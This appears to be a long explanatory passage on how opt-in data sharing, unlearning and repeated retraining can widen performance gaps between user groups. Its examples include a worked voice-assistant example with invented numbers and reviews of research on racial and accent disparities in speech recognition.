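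Requiring consent can also leave too few people in a group to test the model reliably. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond "Biased or Not"*, simulated a classifier that was equally accurate for two groups, and found that small samples could make the measured gap much larger or smaller than the true one. They criticise an earlier comparison, based on only 18 Hispanic students, in which a model seemed to do slightly better for Hispanic students than for White ones, by 0.01 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They recommend reporting a confidence interval for every gap. This would show how uncertain a result from 18 students is, but it would not correct for differences between volunteers and people who refuse, because a large sample of volunteers would still give a narrow interval around the wrong value.

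*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (2023) warns that when people opt out of the data companies gather after releasing a product, retraining on the remaining data can mislead, and developers may lose the detail they need to evaluate some groups. It suggests reweighting the data to match an earlier baseline, but calls this an open problem.

Lin proposes paying a random group of users enough that nearly all of them share their data. This looks much more affordable for testing than for training. Testing on a random 1,000 of B's users would estimate the group's WER with a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is far better than an estimate from 20,000 volunteers that is off by 1.5 points.

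### Removing one group's data on purpose

Researchers can test this directly by training a model with and without some of a group's data. Li, Brooks and Schaub did so for student opt-out in 2019. Li and colleagues later wrote that the study showed that opt-out decisions can affect a model's predictive power for different groups of students, and that developers need to re-evaluate a model when its training set changes. Their summary gives no figures, so it is evidence that an effect exists but doesn't show how large it is.

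A more recent source of evidence is *machine unlearning*, the attempt to remove a person's influence from a trained model after they ask for their data to be deleted. Researchers compare the result with a model retrained from scratch without that data, which is also the comparison a study of consent needs. However, *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that researchers often choose the deleted examples uniformly at random, as if everyone were equally likely to ask for deletion.

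Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, tested uneven deletion on three standard datasets, used to predict whether an American earns over $50,000, whether a bank's customer will take up a deposit account, and whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained a small neural network on each dataset, deleted half the records of either the advantaged or the disadvantaged group, retrained, and compared the results. They defined the groups by sex, race or age.

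After full retraining, the changes in fairness were "weak", and overall accuracy and a related score always changed by less than 5%. Deleting up to 20% of all records at random also made little difference.

This is a real null result, and it shows that losing half of a group's data need not hurt that group. There are some reasons not to stretch it too far:

- Each record has at most 17 features, so half of a group's records may teach a small network nearly everything it can learn. Speech and conversation are far more varied.
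- Overall accuracy can hide a loss to a small group. In the invented example, halving B's recordings from 60,000 to 30,000 raises its WER by 1.7 points but the average across all users by only 0.3.
- Two of the four fairness measures compare how often each group gets a favourable prediction. The other two compare how often the model is right or wrong about people with a given true outcome, which is closer to a performance gap, but none gives each group's total error.
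- The experiment did not make the deleted people differ from others in their group, so it says nothing about volunteers who are unlike refusers.

*Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) also simulated deletions from the minority only, from the majority only, and at random. Overall accuracy stayed nearly flat in some of its comparisons, but this is again weak evidence about a small group. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) takes the opposite view of the risk, that a model can become biased when one group makes most or all of the deletion requests. It introduces a benchmark for this situation in models that handle both images and text.

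Two education studies examined how opt-outs affect statistics rather than AI models. Marland (2017), in *Investigating the Impact of Student Opt Out on Value-Added Measures*, simulated students opting out of the tests that schools use to rate teachers, and found that the number who opted out affected the ratings more than which non-random pattern they followed. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *The Third-Party Access Effect*, found that plausible increases in opt-outs could meaningfully change the data behind a study of learning habits. They also suggest that a model trained without some learners' data could make biased predictions for those learners, and that using it could amplify the problem over time, but they did not train a model to test this.

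### How much one group's data helps another

Under the formula in the invented example, only B's recordings help B. In practice, both groups use mostly the same words and grammar, which a recogniser can learn from anyone. This is called *transfer*, and it is probably the best reason to expect missing data to have small effects, particularly in large models already trained on a great deal of other text or speech.

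Suppose ten recordings from A help the model understand B as much as one recording from B does. Under opt-in, B has the equivalent of 20,000 + 24,000 = 44,000 recordings, and its WER is 9.8 instead of 12.1. With equal consent, it would be 8.5. B's lower consent rate now raises its WER by 1.3 points, compared with 3.0 without transfer.

How well data from other groups can substitute for a missing group's data depends on how similar the groups are. Ocumpaugh, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Population validity for educational data mining models*, studied software that infers students' emotional states, using data from urban, suburban and rural students. Models trained on only one population worked less well across the three than models trained on all of them. The models carried over fairly well between urban and suburban students but less well to rural ones, and even models trained on the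 combined data did not work equally well for everyone.

Large modern models may transfer more than these models did. Still, the result suggests that transfer is least helpful to the groups that differ most from the rest, and those groups may already have been under-served.

### When skewed data favours the missing group

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) proves that biased selection of training data can produce a model biased in the opposite direction. Its main example is an algorithm trained on the results of police searches to predict which pedestrians are carrying contraband.

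Suppose, using invented numbers, that some pedestrians look identical in the police records. Half of them behave suspiciously, which officers can see but the records leave out, and 20% of that half carry contraband. Of the other half, 2% do, so the overall rate is 11%. Officers who search only when they think the chance of contraband is above 10% will search only the suspicious half, and their records will show contraband in 20% of searches. Now suppose the officers are prejudiced against one group and search its members whenever they think the chance is above 1%. They will search everyone in that group and find contraband in 11% of searches. An algorithm trained on these records will predict a risk of 11% for that group and 20% for everyone else, although the true rate is 11% for both.

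Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. It requires that the outcome be known only for people whom somebody selected, that the people selecting apply a different threshold to one group, and that they act on information missing from the data. The outcome must also be recorded without bias. If the developer trains the algorithm to predict whom the police will search, or counts everyone they didn't search as carrying nothing, the algorithm reproduces the prejudice rather than reversing it.

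Opt-in sharing fits these conditions only loosely, since users select themselves. The closest parallel is hiring. If managers who are prejudiced against a group hire only its strongest applicants, a model trained on employees' performance overrates the group's other applicants. Similarly, if only the people in B whom the assistant understands best agree to share their data, a model that predicts user satisfaction would overestimate B's satisfaction. But while an overestimate can get an applicant a job, it doesn't help a user whom the assistant keeps mishearing, and it might convince the company that B needs no help. The theorem also assumes an ideal predictor with unlimited data, so it doesn't account for the effects of having too few examples.

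Opt-in could help B more directly if the people the assistant serves worst were the most willing to share. Suppose a quarter of B's 200,000 users have an accent that the assistant handles poorly, and 20% of them consent in the hope of a better product, compared with 6.7% of the rest. B still supplies 20,000 recordings and 7.7% of the data, but 10,000 of those recordings have that accent, twice as many as if the consent rate had been 10% throughout B.

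## Does the gap grow with each retraining?

Companies retrain speech recognisers and chatbots repeatedly, and each version can affect who supplies data for the next. If people who get poor results stop contributing, the next model learns less about them, serves them worse and loses more of them. In theory, this loop can turn a tiny difference between two groups into a large one. It can also fade out after a few rounds or run in reverse, depending largely on how sharply people react to errors. Most published models describe people who stop using a product, so applying them to people who refuse to share data requires a further inference.

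### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, built the model that much of the later work on this loop starts from. In each round, users try the current model and some of them leave. Newcomers arrive, the developer trains the next model on data from everyone now using the product, and the cycle repeats. The size of each group follows the rule

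λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group *k* in round *t*, Rₖ is the group's average loss under the current model, and bₖ is the number of newcomers. The function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. Training then minimizes the next model's average loss over the new mix of users.

A *fixed point* is a set of group sizes that this rule reproduces round after round. It is *stable* if the group sizes return to it after a small disturbance, and *unstable* if they move further away. User numbers always fluctuate a little, so the group sizes will drift away from an unstable fixed point even if the product treats every group equally there.

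For *K* groups of equal size with equal losses, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the fixed point is unstable if

ρ(∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ) > K(1 − ν) / (−ν′)

∇L lists how steeply each group's loss changes as the model's parameters move, H is the curvature of the average loss, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. The left side measures how far the groups' losses move apart when the mix of users shifts slightly. It is large when the groups' gradients point in opposite directions and the average loss is flat enough for the parameters to move easily. On the right, 1 − ν is the fraction of users who leave each round, and −ν′ is how much that fraction rises for each extra unit of loss. For a given rate of leaving, the right side is smaller and instability more likely when users react more sharply to loss.

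The simplest case has one group at −1 and another at 1. The model is a single number θ, each user's loss is the squared distance from θ to their group, and a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay. With groups of equal size, θ = 0 is best and gives everyone a loss of 1. The two slopes are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so the left side equals 4. (The paper prints the curvature as 1/2, which is its inverse, but its figure of 4 is right.) The right side is 2(1 − e⁻¹)/e⁻¹, or about 3.4. Since 4 is larger, the equal solution is unstable.

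Suppose each group would have 1,000 users in perfect balance, but by chance one has 1,010 and the other 990. Retraining shifts the model to θ = 0.01, slightly closer to the larger group, whose members become a little more likely to stay. In the next round, the groups have about 1,011 and 989 users. The imbalance grows by roughly 10% a round at first, and the model ends up fitted to one group.

The losing group shrinks from 1,000 users to about 640, nearly all of them new, but it never disappears because newcomers keep arriving. The other group keeps almost all its users and continues to grow, so the losing group's share of the data approaches zero even though hundreds of its members try the product in every round.

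The problem is worse if the loss is the plain distance from θ rather than its square, because the best θ then moves all the way to whichever group is larger, even by one user. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that no retention function can then make the equal solution stable.

They also simulated a classifier that served two equal groups well at the start. Each group began with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 more every round, and users left at a rate equal to the classifier's error rate for their group. One dividing line worked for both groups, but the best line for either group alone was no better than chance for the other. Random differences in who supplied data eventually tipped the classifier towards one group. In most runs, the other group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and in the example they describe, that group supplied almost none of the data after 500 rounds. A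 company that retrained monthly would take 25 years to complete 300 rounds, so an unstable system can look fair for a long time.

In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) use the same rule for arrivals and departures, and prove that once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling. Their main assumption is that whenever one group gains share, the model gets better at keeping that group and worse at keeping the other. Common fairness constraints may not prevent the decline. For example, requiring a model to approve applicants from both groups at the same rate won't keep people who are leaving because of errors. The constraint has to equalise whatever is driving people away. They open with the example of a voice assistant that might lose non-native speakers because it understands them poorly, but they did not measure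 this.

### From leaving to refusing

People who refuse to share data usually keep using the product, so they still experience its errors, and the company sees no drop in usage to warn it. Hashimoto and colleagues did not model this, although an appendix to their paper extends the stability result to other rules for how group sizes respond to loss. Replacing retention with consent extends their model, and the response rates in the following examples are invented.

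Take the groups at −1 and 1 again. Suppose they have equal, fixed numbers of users, a fraction e^(−loss) of each group consents, and the company trains only on fresh data. The algebra then reduces to

next θ = tanh(2θ)

While θ is small, tanh(2θ) is almost exactly 2θ, so the imbalance in the data doubles with each retraining. A split of 50.5% to 49.5% becomes about 98% to 2% in nine retrainings. The imbalance grows faster than in the retention example because 63% of the users in each round there were newcomers, split equally between the two groups, which kept pulling the mix back towards balance.

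If people react less sharply and consent at a rate of e^(−0.4 × loss), an imbalance of θ becomes tanh(0.8θ) after the next retraining. Each imbalance is then at most 80% as large as the last, so it shrinks toward zero.

A shortage of recordings can also drive the loop. In the example of the invented voice assistant, which has 800,000 users in group A and 200,000 in group B, a group with *n* recordings gets a WER of 5 + 1000/√*n*. If 30% of each group consents at first, A's WER is 7.0 and B's is 9.1.

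Suppose that after each release, a group's consent rate becomes

0.50 − 0.03 × WER

so that every extra point of error costs three percentage points of consent. With fresh data each round, B's WER rises from 9.1 to 9.7, then 9.9, and stops at 10.0, where 20% of the group consents. A's WER stays near 7.1. The performance gap grows from 2.0 points to 2.9 and no further.

If consent falls more sharply as errors increase, following 0.70 − 0.06 × WER, B's consent rate drops from 30% to 16%, then to 6%, and reaches zero at the third update. Over the same period, its WER rises from 9.1 to 10.7 and then 14.2. After that the formula no longer applies, and B's users would get a recogniser trained entirely on A's speech. Group A reacts to errors in the same way, but its WER barely changes because it has so many recordings.

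A simple multiplier tells these cases apart. Let *s* be the fall in the consent rate per point of WER, *E* the part of the WER that more data could remove, and *c* the current consent rate. A small change in consent leads to a further change that is

*s* × *E* / (2*c*)

times as large. Where B comes to rest in the milder case, this is 0.03 × 5 / 0.4, or 0.375, so each further change is much smaller than the last. In the sharper case, it starts at 0.41, which also looks harmless. But as B loses recordings, *E* rises and *c* falls, and by the second model the multiplier is 1.1. From then on, each loss of consent causes a bigger one.

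A tipping point lies between the two cases. Both response lines give 30% consent at a WER of about 6.7. Among lines through that point, B stabilizes if consent falls by up to about 3.8 percentage points for each extra point of WER, and loses all its data if consent falls any faster.

In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) find a similar threshold for people leaving a recommendation service. When the two groups' tastes overlap in a certain way, the service keeps both groups if the larger group's share is below a critical value, but can drive the smaller group out if that share is above it. The critical value changes as people join and leave. In one simulation, participation by both groups rose until the threshold dropped below the favoured group's share. The system then reversed and eventually lost the other group entirely. A gap that stays steady or narrows over a few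 releases is therefore weak evidence that the loop is harmless.

The overall average can also mislead, because it can improve as a badly served group shrinks and counts for less in it, as Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) note in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*. In the sharper case above, a company that tested each model on recordings from current volunteers would measure an average WER of 7.4, 7.6 and 7.5 for the first three models. Once nobody in B consented, the measured average would drop to 7.1, the best result so far.

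### What slows the loop or reverses it

The more extreme case assumes that the company discards its old recordings, that every user reconsiders consent after each release, and that the model learns nothing about B's speech from A's. Changing any one of these assumptions prevents the collapse.

| Version of the example | B's WER | Gap in WER |
|---|---|---|
| Milder response | 9.1 → 10.0 | 2.0 → 2.9 |
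| Sharper response | 9.1 → 14.2, then no data | 2.0 → 7.0, then no data |
| Sharper, keeping all old recordings | 9.1 → 7.4 by the fourth model | 2.0 → 1.4 |
| Sharper, with half of users new each round | 9.1 → 10.0 | 2.0 → 2.9 |
| Sharper, with ten of A's recordings worth one of B's | 8.5 → 9.7 | 1.4 → 2.6 |
| Badly served users share more | 9.1 → 8.7 | 2.0 → 1.7 |

Keeping old recordings makes the biggest difference. B's consent rate still halves after the first release, but the new recordings add to the 60,000 the company already has, so the second model is better for B than the first and consent begins to recover. The response to errors still widens the gap, which is 1.4 points by the fourth model and would have been 1.0 if 30% of both groups had consented throughout.

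Privacy rules, such as Apple's two-year limit on keeping most Siri recordings, restrict how far a company can rely on old data. Deleting it protects users but also makes each model depend more on whoever is willing to share at the time.

Newcomers slow the gap's growth because they haven't yet experienced the product's errors. The table assumes that half of each group is new in every round and that 30% of newcomers in each group consent. Averaging them with existing users halves how strongly consent responds to errors, which turns the sharper line into the milder one. Asking for consent during device setup should weaken the loop in the same way, unless people already know the product from an older device or from friends.

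A steady supply of newcomers can keep the gap from growing even when users react more sharply to loss. In the retention example with groups at −1 and 1, suppose only a fraction e^(−2 × loss) of users stay. About 86% then leave each round, and equal numbers of newcomers from both groups replace them. Any imbalance shrinks to roughly two-thirds of its size in the next round, so the equal solution becomes stable. This works only if the newcomers are balanced, and a product with a poor reputation in one group may not attract many newcomers from that group.

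Transfer from A's recordings also prevents collapse, since B's users always benefit from the equivalent of at least about 22,000 recordings, but the gap still grows by more than a point.

In the last row, consent instead rises with WER, at 0.10 + 0.03 × WER, as it might if dissatisfied users sent more corrections or ratings. The group with more errors then supplies more data per person, and its WER falls. This requires the feedback to be usable. A developer may learn from a rating that an answer was bad but not what a good one would have been, and a corrected transcript is much more informative.

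Imperfect training can also be stabilising. Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, study groups that grow when the model is more accurate for them than for others. If the developer could find the most accurate possible model at every retraining, only outcomes in which a single group survives would be stable. Real training relies on limited data and a substitute for the true error rate, and Saig and Rosenfeld show that these imperfections can let groups coexist.

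In one of their experiments, a neural network learned to read handwritten digits from two groups, one writing mostly even digits and the other mostly odd. The researchers deliberately mislabelled some of each group's most common digits, and the network memorised these mistakes. Each group was therefore harmed more by its own data than by the other group's, so whichever group grew became less well served, and the balance returned. Coexistence is therefore possible, but it depends on a rather special pattern of mistakes. The theory also assumes that developers train only on current data and that no outside force, such as a supply of newcomers, keeps a group from dying out.

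### When users can go elsewhere

Competition changes the effect of retraining, because people whom one service understands poorly can take their data to another. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, model several services that each retrain on their own users, while users gradually shift towards whichever service works better for them. The stable outcomes generally place each group with a single service. Repeated retraining can drive a group away when there is only one service, but in this model total error across all users never rises, so retraining leads to specialised services that suit their users better.

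A small group can still do badly when there are fewer services than groups, because it may share a service with a much larger group and get a model fitted mostly to that group. In a simulation with 50 groups, Dean and colleagues started with two services and kept splitting them until there were as many services as groups. Total error fell, but some groups' error rose when new services appeared.

The benefit also comes from people switching to a rival. Someone who turns off data sharing but stays with the same voice assistant gives a rival nothing to learn from, and a speaker of a language that only one company supports has no rival to switch to.

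In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) reach a less optimistic conclusion using a different measure, each service's error across the whole population, including people who don't use it. In their setup, users sometimes choose the best service and sometimes stick with a favourite out of habit or loyalty. When habit or loyalty determines at least half of choices, a service's error across the population can become arbitrarily large, even though a model that works well for everyone exists. They call this the "overspecialization trap", in which the service fits its own users and gets no data from anyone else.

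The proposed remedy is for a service to train partly on its rivals' predictions. In a simulation that used census records to predict whether people had jobs, this raised one service's accuracy across the population from about 60% to 78%, close to that of a model trained on everyone's data. A company whose users in group B refuse to share recordings could in principle train on transcripts from a competitor's speech recogniser. It would still need some speech from group B to run through that recogniser, and the transcripts would be only as accurate as the competitor's model.

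### Evidence from real users

Shashidhar and colleagues analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service, counting users as having left if they were inactive for 30 days. Close to half of the users who mostly chose niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular music. Users who left also tended to click items further down the list of recommendations, which suggests the service had ranked what they wanted too low.

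This fits the loop, but it doesn't show that poor recommendations caused people to leave. Fans of niche music might switch services more often for other reasons, such as a missing catalogue. The researchers then fitted their model to the logs and simulated successive retrainings. The niche group declined in that simulation, but the researchers did not observe the decline on the service itself. Hashimoto and colleagues similarly simulated later rounds using people's answers about whether they would keep using an autocomplete system.

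Work that deals more directly with consent is theoretical. In *The Price of Ignorance* (2026), users decide whether to withdraw their data from a trained model by weighing privacy and payment against the model's accuracy. Accuracy falls as more users withdraw, so those who care about it have a reason to leave their data in. This incentive counteracts the loop only weakly, because one person's recordings hardly affect a model with millions of users. The paper's formula also assumes the same accuracy for all users, whereas the loop depends on accuracy differing between groups.

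*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) gives an example in which each group's share depends on how well the model seems to work for that group, and repeated retraining settles at an unfair outcome. In another example, the shares stay fixed at 70% and 30%, but people change their data to get better decisions from the model. Retraining ends with 100% accuracy for one group and 88% for the other, so a gap can persist even if nobody leaves or refuses to share data.

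None of these works measures whether people become less willing to share data when a product makes more mistakes for them, or whether dissatisfied users send more corrections. A company could find out during a gradual release by choosing at random who gets the new model first, then comparing consent rates, corrections and errors between the two sets of users within each group. The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. In the voice-assistant example, if each extra point of WER lowered consent by one percentage point instead of three or six, B's WER would rise only from 9.1 to 9.3.

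## What does speech recognition show?

A feedback loop between errors and consent has to start from a performance gap, and researchers have measured such gaps in speech recognition many times. They run recordings of speakers from different groups through finished systems and count the errors. They can then see which groups get worse transcripts, but the cause is harder to determine because companies rarely reveal whose speech they trained on.

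### Five commercial systems in 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It used interviews that linguists had recorded with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, and matched the excerpts by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system made the fewest errors (27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers) and Apple's the most (45% and 23%). WER exceeded 50%, high enough to make a transcript useless, in 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

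A recogniser of that period had two main parts, and either could have caused the gap. The acoustic model identified the sounds a person made, and the language model estimated which sequences of words were likely. Koenecke and colleagues first found that every system's vocabulary included 98–99% of the words each group used. They couldn't inspect the companies' language models, so they measured the perplexity of public ones such as GPT-2. Perplexity is roughly the number of reasonable next words a model has to choose from. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers', so the Black speakers' words were slightly easier to predict. Some features of African American English were harder for it to predict, though. Its perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor", compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".

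Koenecke and colleagues then found 206 matched phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. Error rates were still about twice as high for the Black speakers. Since the words were identical, the researchers attributed the gap to the acoustic models. They thought the likely cause was a shortage of training audio from Black speakers, but they could not check because they had no access to the training data.

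### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

Recognisers have since become much larger and learned from far more speech. To test whether the gap had closed, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026, *Connecting the Dots*) ran 16 systems on the same recordings. The systems were released between October 2021 and November 2025 by eight organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

The recordings came from four collections that none of the development teams had used as benchmarks, and the researchers divided them into eight datasets. In three collections, most speakers learned English as a second language, and the fourth covers accents in Britain and Ireland. For each dataset, Metzger and colleagues calculated the gap in word error rate (WER) between the accent with the highest average WER and a standard accent. The standard was southern British English for the British and Irish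 recordings and mainstream US English for the rest. The gap therefore reflects the worst-served accent in each dataset rather than a typical one.

Averaged over the whole period, it ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The researchers then correlated the size of the gap with the systems' release dates. It declined significantly in only two of the eight datasets, and neither decline was very reassuring:

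- In the British and Irish recordings (correlation −0.75), the latest releases widened the gap again. With Meta's Omnilingual, the newest system, it was back at the average for the period.
- In L2-Arctic, a set of sentences read by second-language speakers (correlation −0.60), the system that did best on Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points.

With only 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a slow improvement in the other six datasets. The result is still good evidence that the gap doesn't reliably close as models grow.

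For each accent, Metzger and colleagues also averaged the rise in WER across every pair of systems in which the later one did worse than the earlier one.

| Recordings | Worst-served accent | Average rise, worst-served accent | Average rise, standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, scripted | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
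| Britain and Ireland | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Hearing-test sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| Hearing-test sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The rise was larger for the worst-served accent in every dataset, and significantly larger in all but the Speech Accent Archive and the British and Irish recordings. The most extreme case involved speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Their word error rate on the second list of hearing-test sentences was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS, released in 2023, than with the version of OpenAI's Whisper that came before it. NVIDIA's Canary topped a public leaderboard with an error rate of about 5%, but it transcribed a Nkore speaker's "draw me a sheep" as "turn me a say", which an earlier version of Whisper had transcribed correctly.

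The method probably exaggerates this contrast somewhat. One very bad result raises an accent's average WER, which makes the researchers more likely to select that accent as the worst-served. The unscripted L2-Arctic set also has only one recording of the standard accent, made by one of the researchers. More importantly for the feedback loop, consecutive systems usually came from different organisations. A rise in errors between Whisper and MMS therefore matters to someone choosing a recogniser, but it doesn't show what happens when a company retrains on its own users' recordings.

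### Why nobody catches the errors before release

Metzger and colleagues blame the benchmarks used to test new systems. Developers often use these to check that a model hasn't become worse at things it already did well. MMS, for example, was an attempt to cover many more languages, so its developers could accept slightly worse results in English if the benchmarks showed only a small drop. If those benchmarks contain mostly mainstream US English, they are unlikely to show whether the model has become much worse for speakers with other accents.

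The technical reports for the 16 systems describe 61 evaluations on English benchmarks, 12 of which considered accent diversity to some degree. Mainstream US English was always included. Even when a benchmark has varied accents, a system can score well overall while doing badly on some of them. VoxPopuli, a collection of European speech, has 29 hours of accented English among 1,800 transcribed hours, so poor results on those 29 hours could have little effect on the overall score.

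Metzger and colleagues did not test whether developers who check more accents avoid these declines. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, show more directly how an average can mislead. To reduce the computation a recogniser needs, they removed layers from the part that processes sound, then retrained the part that connects it to a language model. Removing two layers lowered the average WER from 21.6% to 21.1%, so a developer going by the average would have chosen the smaller model. But WER for Black speakers rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, and no other group saw a significant rise.

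After Kolluri and colleagues removed eight layers, the gap between Black and Asian speakers grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points. They used the same training recordings throughout, so performance gaps can grow a great deal without any change in who supplies the data.

### How much of the gap comes from the recording?

The identical-phrase test controlled for words but not for microphones or background noise. Koenecke and colleagues took their recordings of Black speakers from one archive and those of white speakers from another, so differences in recording quality could account for some of the gap. Changye Li, Trevor Cohen and Serguei Pakhomov raised this problem in a 2024 paper on "confounding by provenance".

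Some evidence suggests that dialect matters too. Among the Black speakers, error rates rose with the number of African American English features in a person's speech. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few of these features, the median WER was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. This evidence is inconclusive because recording quality could also have varied between the places where linguists interviewed Black speakers.

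*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) made a cleaner comparison by using speakers from one region, the Pacific Northwest, whom linguists had recorded under consistent conditions. The sixteen speakers, four from each of four ethnic groups, read lists of words aloud, saying each word within the same sentence. The study tested the 2022 versions of four commercial systems.

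| WER | African American | White | Chicano | Yakama (Native American) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The gap between Black and white speakers averages about 5 points here, but it is zero for IBM, even though Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems. With four people per group, a single hard-to-recognise voice could change these figures considerably. Scott and colleagues attribute much of the disparity to vowels. For instance, some speakers pronounce "caught" and "cot" differently, but the recognisers transcribed both as "cot". However, the three pronunciation features they tabulate explain very few of Apple's errors on African American speech, since they coincided with at most 13 of the 1,854.

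In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested four speech recognisers on conversations between patients and nurses in home health care. According to a summary in *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), an article about transcription software for nurses, all four did significantly worse for Black patients than for white ones, which is consistent with the 2020 study.

Many newer recognisers use a large language model as the decoder, the part that writes the transcript. Since these models learn largely from standard written English, they might "correct" dialect speech into words the speaker never said. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on Americans reading the same set of sentences and concluded that such decoders do not amplify racial bias. They divided the WER of the worst-served ethnic group by that of the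 best-served one. The lowest ratio among the competitive models was 2.28, for IBM's Granite-8B, which has a language-model decoder. The three versions of Whisper, which have no separate language model, scored between 3.13 and 4.04.

Black speakers still had the highest word error rate in all nine models, and the new decoders look less favourable when Black speakers are compared only with white speakers.

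| Model | Language-model decoder? | Black speakers' WER | White speakers' WER | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | No | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | No | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | No | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Granite-8B | Yes | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

All five models with language-model decoders, including three not shown here, have a wider gap between Black and white speakers than Whisper-large-v3 does. Whisper scores worse on the researchers' own measure because it did so well for its best-served group, Asian speakers, whose WER was 3.3%. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that the models were trained on different speech, so the comparison can't isolate the decoder's effect.

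Qwen3-1.7B has the largest ratio in the table, yet it is also the most accurate for Black speakers. Similarly, Roll and Graham (2025) report in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* that the relative gap between native and non-native speakers widens as models improve. On a standard passage, the smallest Whisper model had a WER of 3.6% for native speakers and 11.9% for non-native speakers, while a large version had 0.9% and 4.2%. The ratio rose from 3.3 to 4.7, but the absolute gap fell from 8.3 points to 3.3. The larger model served non-native speakers better, even though native speakers gained more in proportion.

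Larger models can also be worse in absolute terms. Ginjala and colleagues found that the word error rate for Indian-accented speech rose from 13.2% in Whisper-medium to 19.0% in Whisper-large-v3. About half the larger model's errors were words it inserted. It also changed the meaning of what people said, transcribing "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens".

Poor recording quality can change the measured gap between groups. When the same researchers added moderate background noise, Qwen3-1.7B's WER rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian ones. When they blanked out 30% of the audio, the ratio between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups shrank in every model, because everyone's transcripts were poor. A company that compares groups using recordings from noisy homes could therefore overestimate the gap or miss it.

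The mix of recordings can even reverse a comparison between groups of speakers. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) pooled five collections in *Beyond Word Error Rate* and found that the non-native speakers' samples were comparatively easy to transcribe. Two of those collections feature people with speech or language disorders, which may have made native speech seem harder to transcribe than it usually is.

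### What people do when a system mishears them

Word error rate counts every wrong word equally and leaves out the effort people make to avoid errors. Cheng and colleagues call the burden on people who must keep adapting their pronunciation or correcting transcripts, to get results that others get without trying, a "diversity tax."

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented varieties of American English in Atlanta, the Gulf Coast, Miami Beach and Tucson. When a system failed to understand them, 83% repeated themselves. At the three sites where the survey offered more detailed options, 71% slowed down and 73% spoke louder. One Gulf Coast participant described putting on "my white voice" for Siri. An earlier study of African American users, *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021),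 found that recognition errors made people feel "othered".

These adjustments may also distort the data used to improve the model. If people speak naturally at home but use more careful, standard speech with a voice assistant, the next model would learn little about how they normally talk, even if all of them agreed to share their recordings. A test on those recordings would also underestimate the model's errors on their natural speech. None of these studies measured how large the effect is.

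About half the participants (49.8%) said they stopped using the technology when it failed. The share ranged from 36% on the Gulf Coast to 80% in Tucson, where most participants were Native American. Liang and Wassink interpret these answers as abandonment, but everyone in the sample had reported using voice technology regularly, so some probably meant that they gave up on a particular request.

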